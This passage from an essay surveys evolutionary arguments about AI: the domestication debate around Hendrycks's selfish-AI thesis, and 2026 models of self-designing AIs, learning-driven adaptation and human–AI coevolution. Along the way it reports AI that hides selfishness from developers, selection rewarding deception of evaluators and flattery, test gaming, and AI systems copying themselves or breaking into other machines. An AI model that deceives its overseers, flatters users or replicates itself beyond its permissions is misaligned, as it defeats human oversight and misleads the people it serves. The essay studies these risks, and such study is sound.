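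Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI can meet the conditions but reject the conclusion. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, such as how faithful copying is and how much success depends on an individual's own traits. They place AI far from the typical biological case because developers borrow ideas across lineages, redesign systems in large leaps, and partly understand what a change will do.

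Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is who does the selecting. Lewontin's conditions apply equally to wolves and dogs because they don't depend on who selects. But breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and they put today's AI in this category, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. They argue that Hendrycks starts from the minimal definition of natural selection but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems for lethality, as people have bred dogs for fighting.

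One objection is that a selfish AI might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Their reply works against the claim that selection creates selfishness, but less well against the claim that selection could preserve selfishness that training produced by accident. They also say their argument does not rule out other kinds of catastrophe from deceptive AI.

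Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry repeated the warning in 2026. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can evolve. It separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three want human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be centralised and complete.

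The two sides draw nearly the same distinction, as Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) points out, but they disagree about how near the dangerous case is. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* classes AI developers' current techniques as domesticated evolution, because humans define the benchmarks and decide what to copy at each stage.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeding can go wrong too, because people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by breaking into other machines. They concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but say it could lead to the ecosystem scenario and argue for precaution given the stakes. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk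 thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) add that regulators cannot use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

For hubs, routers and app stores, the breeder scenario fits better, since people decide on nearly every copy. But the thousands of breeders have no common plan. Boudry and Friederich mention an intermediate case that Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people change a breed simply by keeping the animals they like. App developers who keep whichever model pleases their users may similarly make flattery more common without anyone intending it. Hendrycks's broader worry about harmful traits therefore doesn't depend on AI escaping human control, although the prediction of selfish, power-seeking AIs largely does.

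### A theory of self-designing AIs

Three mathematical models from 2026 replace the Moran process with assumptions closer to AI. The one by Harris describes AI systems that design their own successors. If y(t) lists how common each program is in generation t, then

y(t + 1) = QF y(t).

F multiplies each program's abundance by its fitness, meaning the computing resources that people allocate to its descendants. Q contains the probabilities that each program designs each possible successor. People control F but not Q. The total abundance can grow or shrink, and the programs form a tree in which no design recurs.

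A program's long-run success depends on its lineage exponent, the long-run average growth factor of all its descendants together, calculated as a geometric mean over the generations. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have 1.1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants have 1.2. A's lineage is twice as large after one generation, but B's overtakes it in the ninth. In the Moran process, A would be the fitter variant because copies are exact.

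Without further assumptions, average fitness need not rise and can fall to zero, because a good program may design bad successors. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if that value is finite and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which reproduces only itself. Locked copies preserve what earlier programs achieved. An old model version on a hub is similar because its weights never change, but it preserves earlier achievements in this way only if people keep giving it resources.

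Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of a reward for usefulness and a reward for deceiving human evaluators. If programs can approach the maximum of both rewards at once, selection with locked copies drives both to their maximum. Harris suggests judging programs by objective tests instead of human opinion. Programs could still learn to game the tests, but selection would no longer favour deceiving people in particular.

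The theory assumes no merging and no communication between AIs. It also tracks average abundances, so a fit lineage can't die out by chance, though this often happens in the Moran process.

### Learning and search

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three ways in which a population can adjust to a change in its environment. Each generation, one of two actions succeeds, and only the individuals that chose it reproduce. If the first action succeeds with probability p, a population grows fastest when a fraction p of its members choose it. For any other fraction f, the growth it loses per generation, measured in logarithms, is

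p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

The main example raises p from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, and the rest have the old one. Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed, so the rare type has to displace the common one. Under Lamarckian evolution, the common type also learns and passes on what it learned. Under agent-directed evolution, the common type first generates variants of itself and keeps the best. The rate in the table is the long-run speed at which the lost growth shrinks.

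| Mechanism | What the common type does each generation | Rate | Generations to remove 99% of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Stays the same | 0.16 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Closes 10% of its gap to the best behaviour | 0.21 | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Tries one variant, which closes up to half the gap, then learns as above | 0.82 | 6.2 |

The first two have similar long-run rates, so most of the difference between 145 and 22 generations comes from the time a rare type needs to become common, which Lo and Zhao call the seed penalty. In this example, making the type ten times rarer adds about 28 generations to the Darwinian time. Learning removes the penalty because the common type improves without the rare one having to spread first. This happens when a company adds a rival's best feature to its own default model. Free choice removes a similar obstacle by letting buyers pick the rare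 model directly.

Faster adaptation can also be worse. Suppose the best fraction is 0.6, but the test used to judge variants gives 0.55 the highest score. With the settings in the table, the agent-directed lineage halves its measured loss in less than one generation, yet its true loss never disappears. The population recovers only as the rare type outgrows this lineage, which halves the true loss about once every 68 generations by Lo and Zhao's formula. This correction is slower when the wrong target is closer to the right one.

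This model leaves out the role of chance in small populations, and it assumes that learning moves reliably towards its target. It is most useful for separating improvement within a model family from the replacement of one family by another, which the Moran process can't do.

### A model of human and AI coevolution

In the third model, selection also acts on the people who decide which AI systems to keep. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) suppose that copies of an AI can either spend some resources on helping humans or spend them all on replicating. All copies in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit them all at once, much as a retirement does.

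After such a failure, humans restore some of the copies, preferably those that helped them. Helping therefore works like insurance, with a small cost in normal times and a benefit in a crisis. If humans provide restoration but no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that maximises a lineage's long-run growth is

p/c − [(1 − p) / (2s − 1)] × [(1 − s) + hA/hH],

limited to values between 0 and 1. Here p is the chance of a failure in each AI generation, c is the fraction of normal reproduction that helping costs, and s, which must be above one half, is how accurately humans direct their restoration. The last term compares the lineage's ability to restore itself, hA, with the humans' ability to restore it, hH.

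With p = 0.02, c = 0.05 and s = 0.9, a lineage that cannot restore itself does best when 28% of its behaviour is helpful. If it can restore itself even 23% as well as humans can, the best share falls to zero. So selection can favour helpfulness and then remove it as AI systems become more independent.

Humans may also stop rewarding helpful AIs. Checking which AIs are helpful takes effort, while everyone shares the benefits, so selection among humans can favour those who don't check. App developers face a similar temptation to skip testing models for flattery.

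Even if some helpfulness survives, it may be too little to keep the human population growing. In one set of 1,000 simulations, the AI population became helpful enough within ten human generations in 52% of runs. The runs started identically and differed only in when the failures occurred. The 52% is not a forecast, because the effects of AI on human population growth were assumed rather than estimated.

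### One-way and two-way influence

None of these three models has a replacement graph, so they can't represent a market in which some people choose freely and others follow a default. Evolutionary graph theory is therefore still useful. Its exact probabilities for star graphs depend on copying and don't apply to buyers who choose from a list, but its distinction between one-way and two-way influence still applies because it needs much weaker assumptions.

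The earlier conclusions about one-way defaults, and about rival companies that each have their own default, hold whether the number of users is fixed or growing and whether fitness is constant or changes weekly. These limits stop applying to an account only if its user can choose the model.

Suppose 60 of 100 apps follow a platform's default and the other 40 choose freely between a resident model and a newcomer. If the default is always the resident, a newcomer with r = 1.1 settles at about 21 apps and one with r = 0.9 at about 19. If the platform instead makes its default whichever model the free choosers use more on average, the better newcomer ends up with about 81 apps, while the worse one stays at 19. This feedback increases the difference between the newcomers from two apps to 62. A platform that looked at only one week of choices by 40 apps would often pick the worse model by chance,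 so it would need a long record or many more free choosers to get the full effect.
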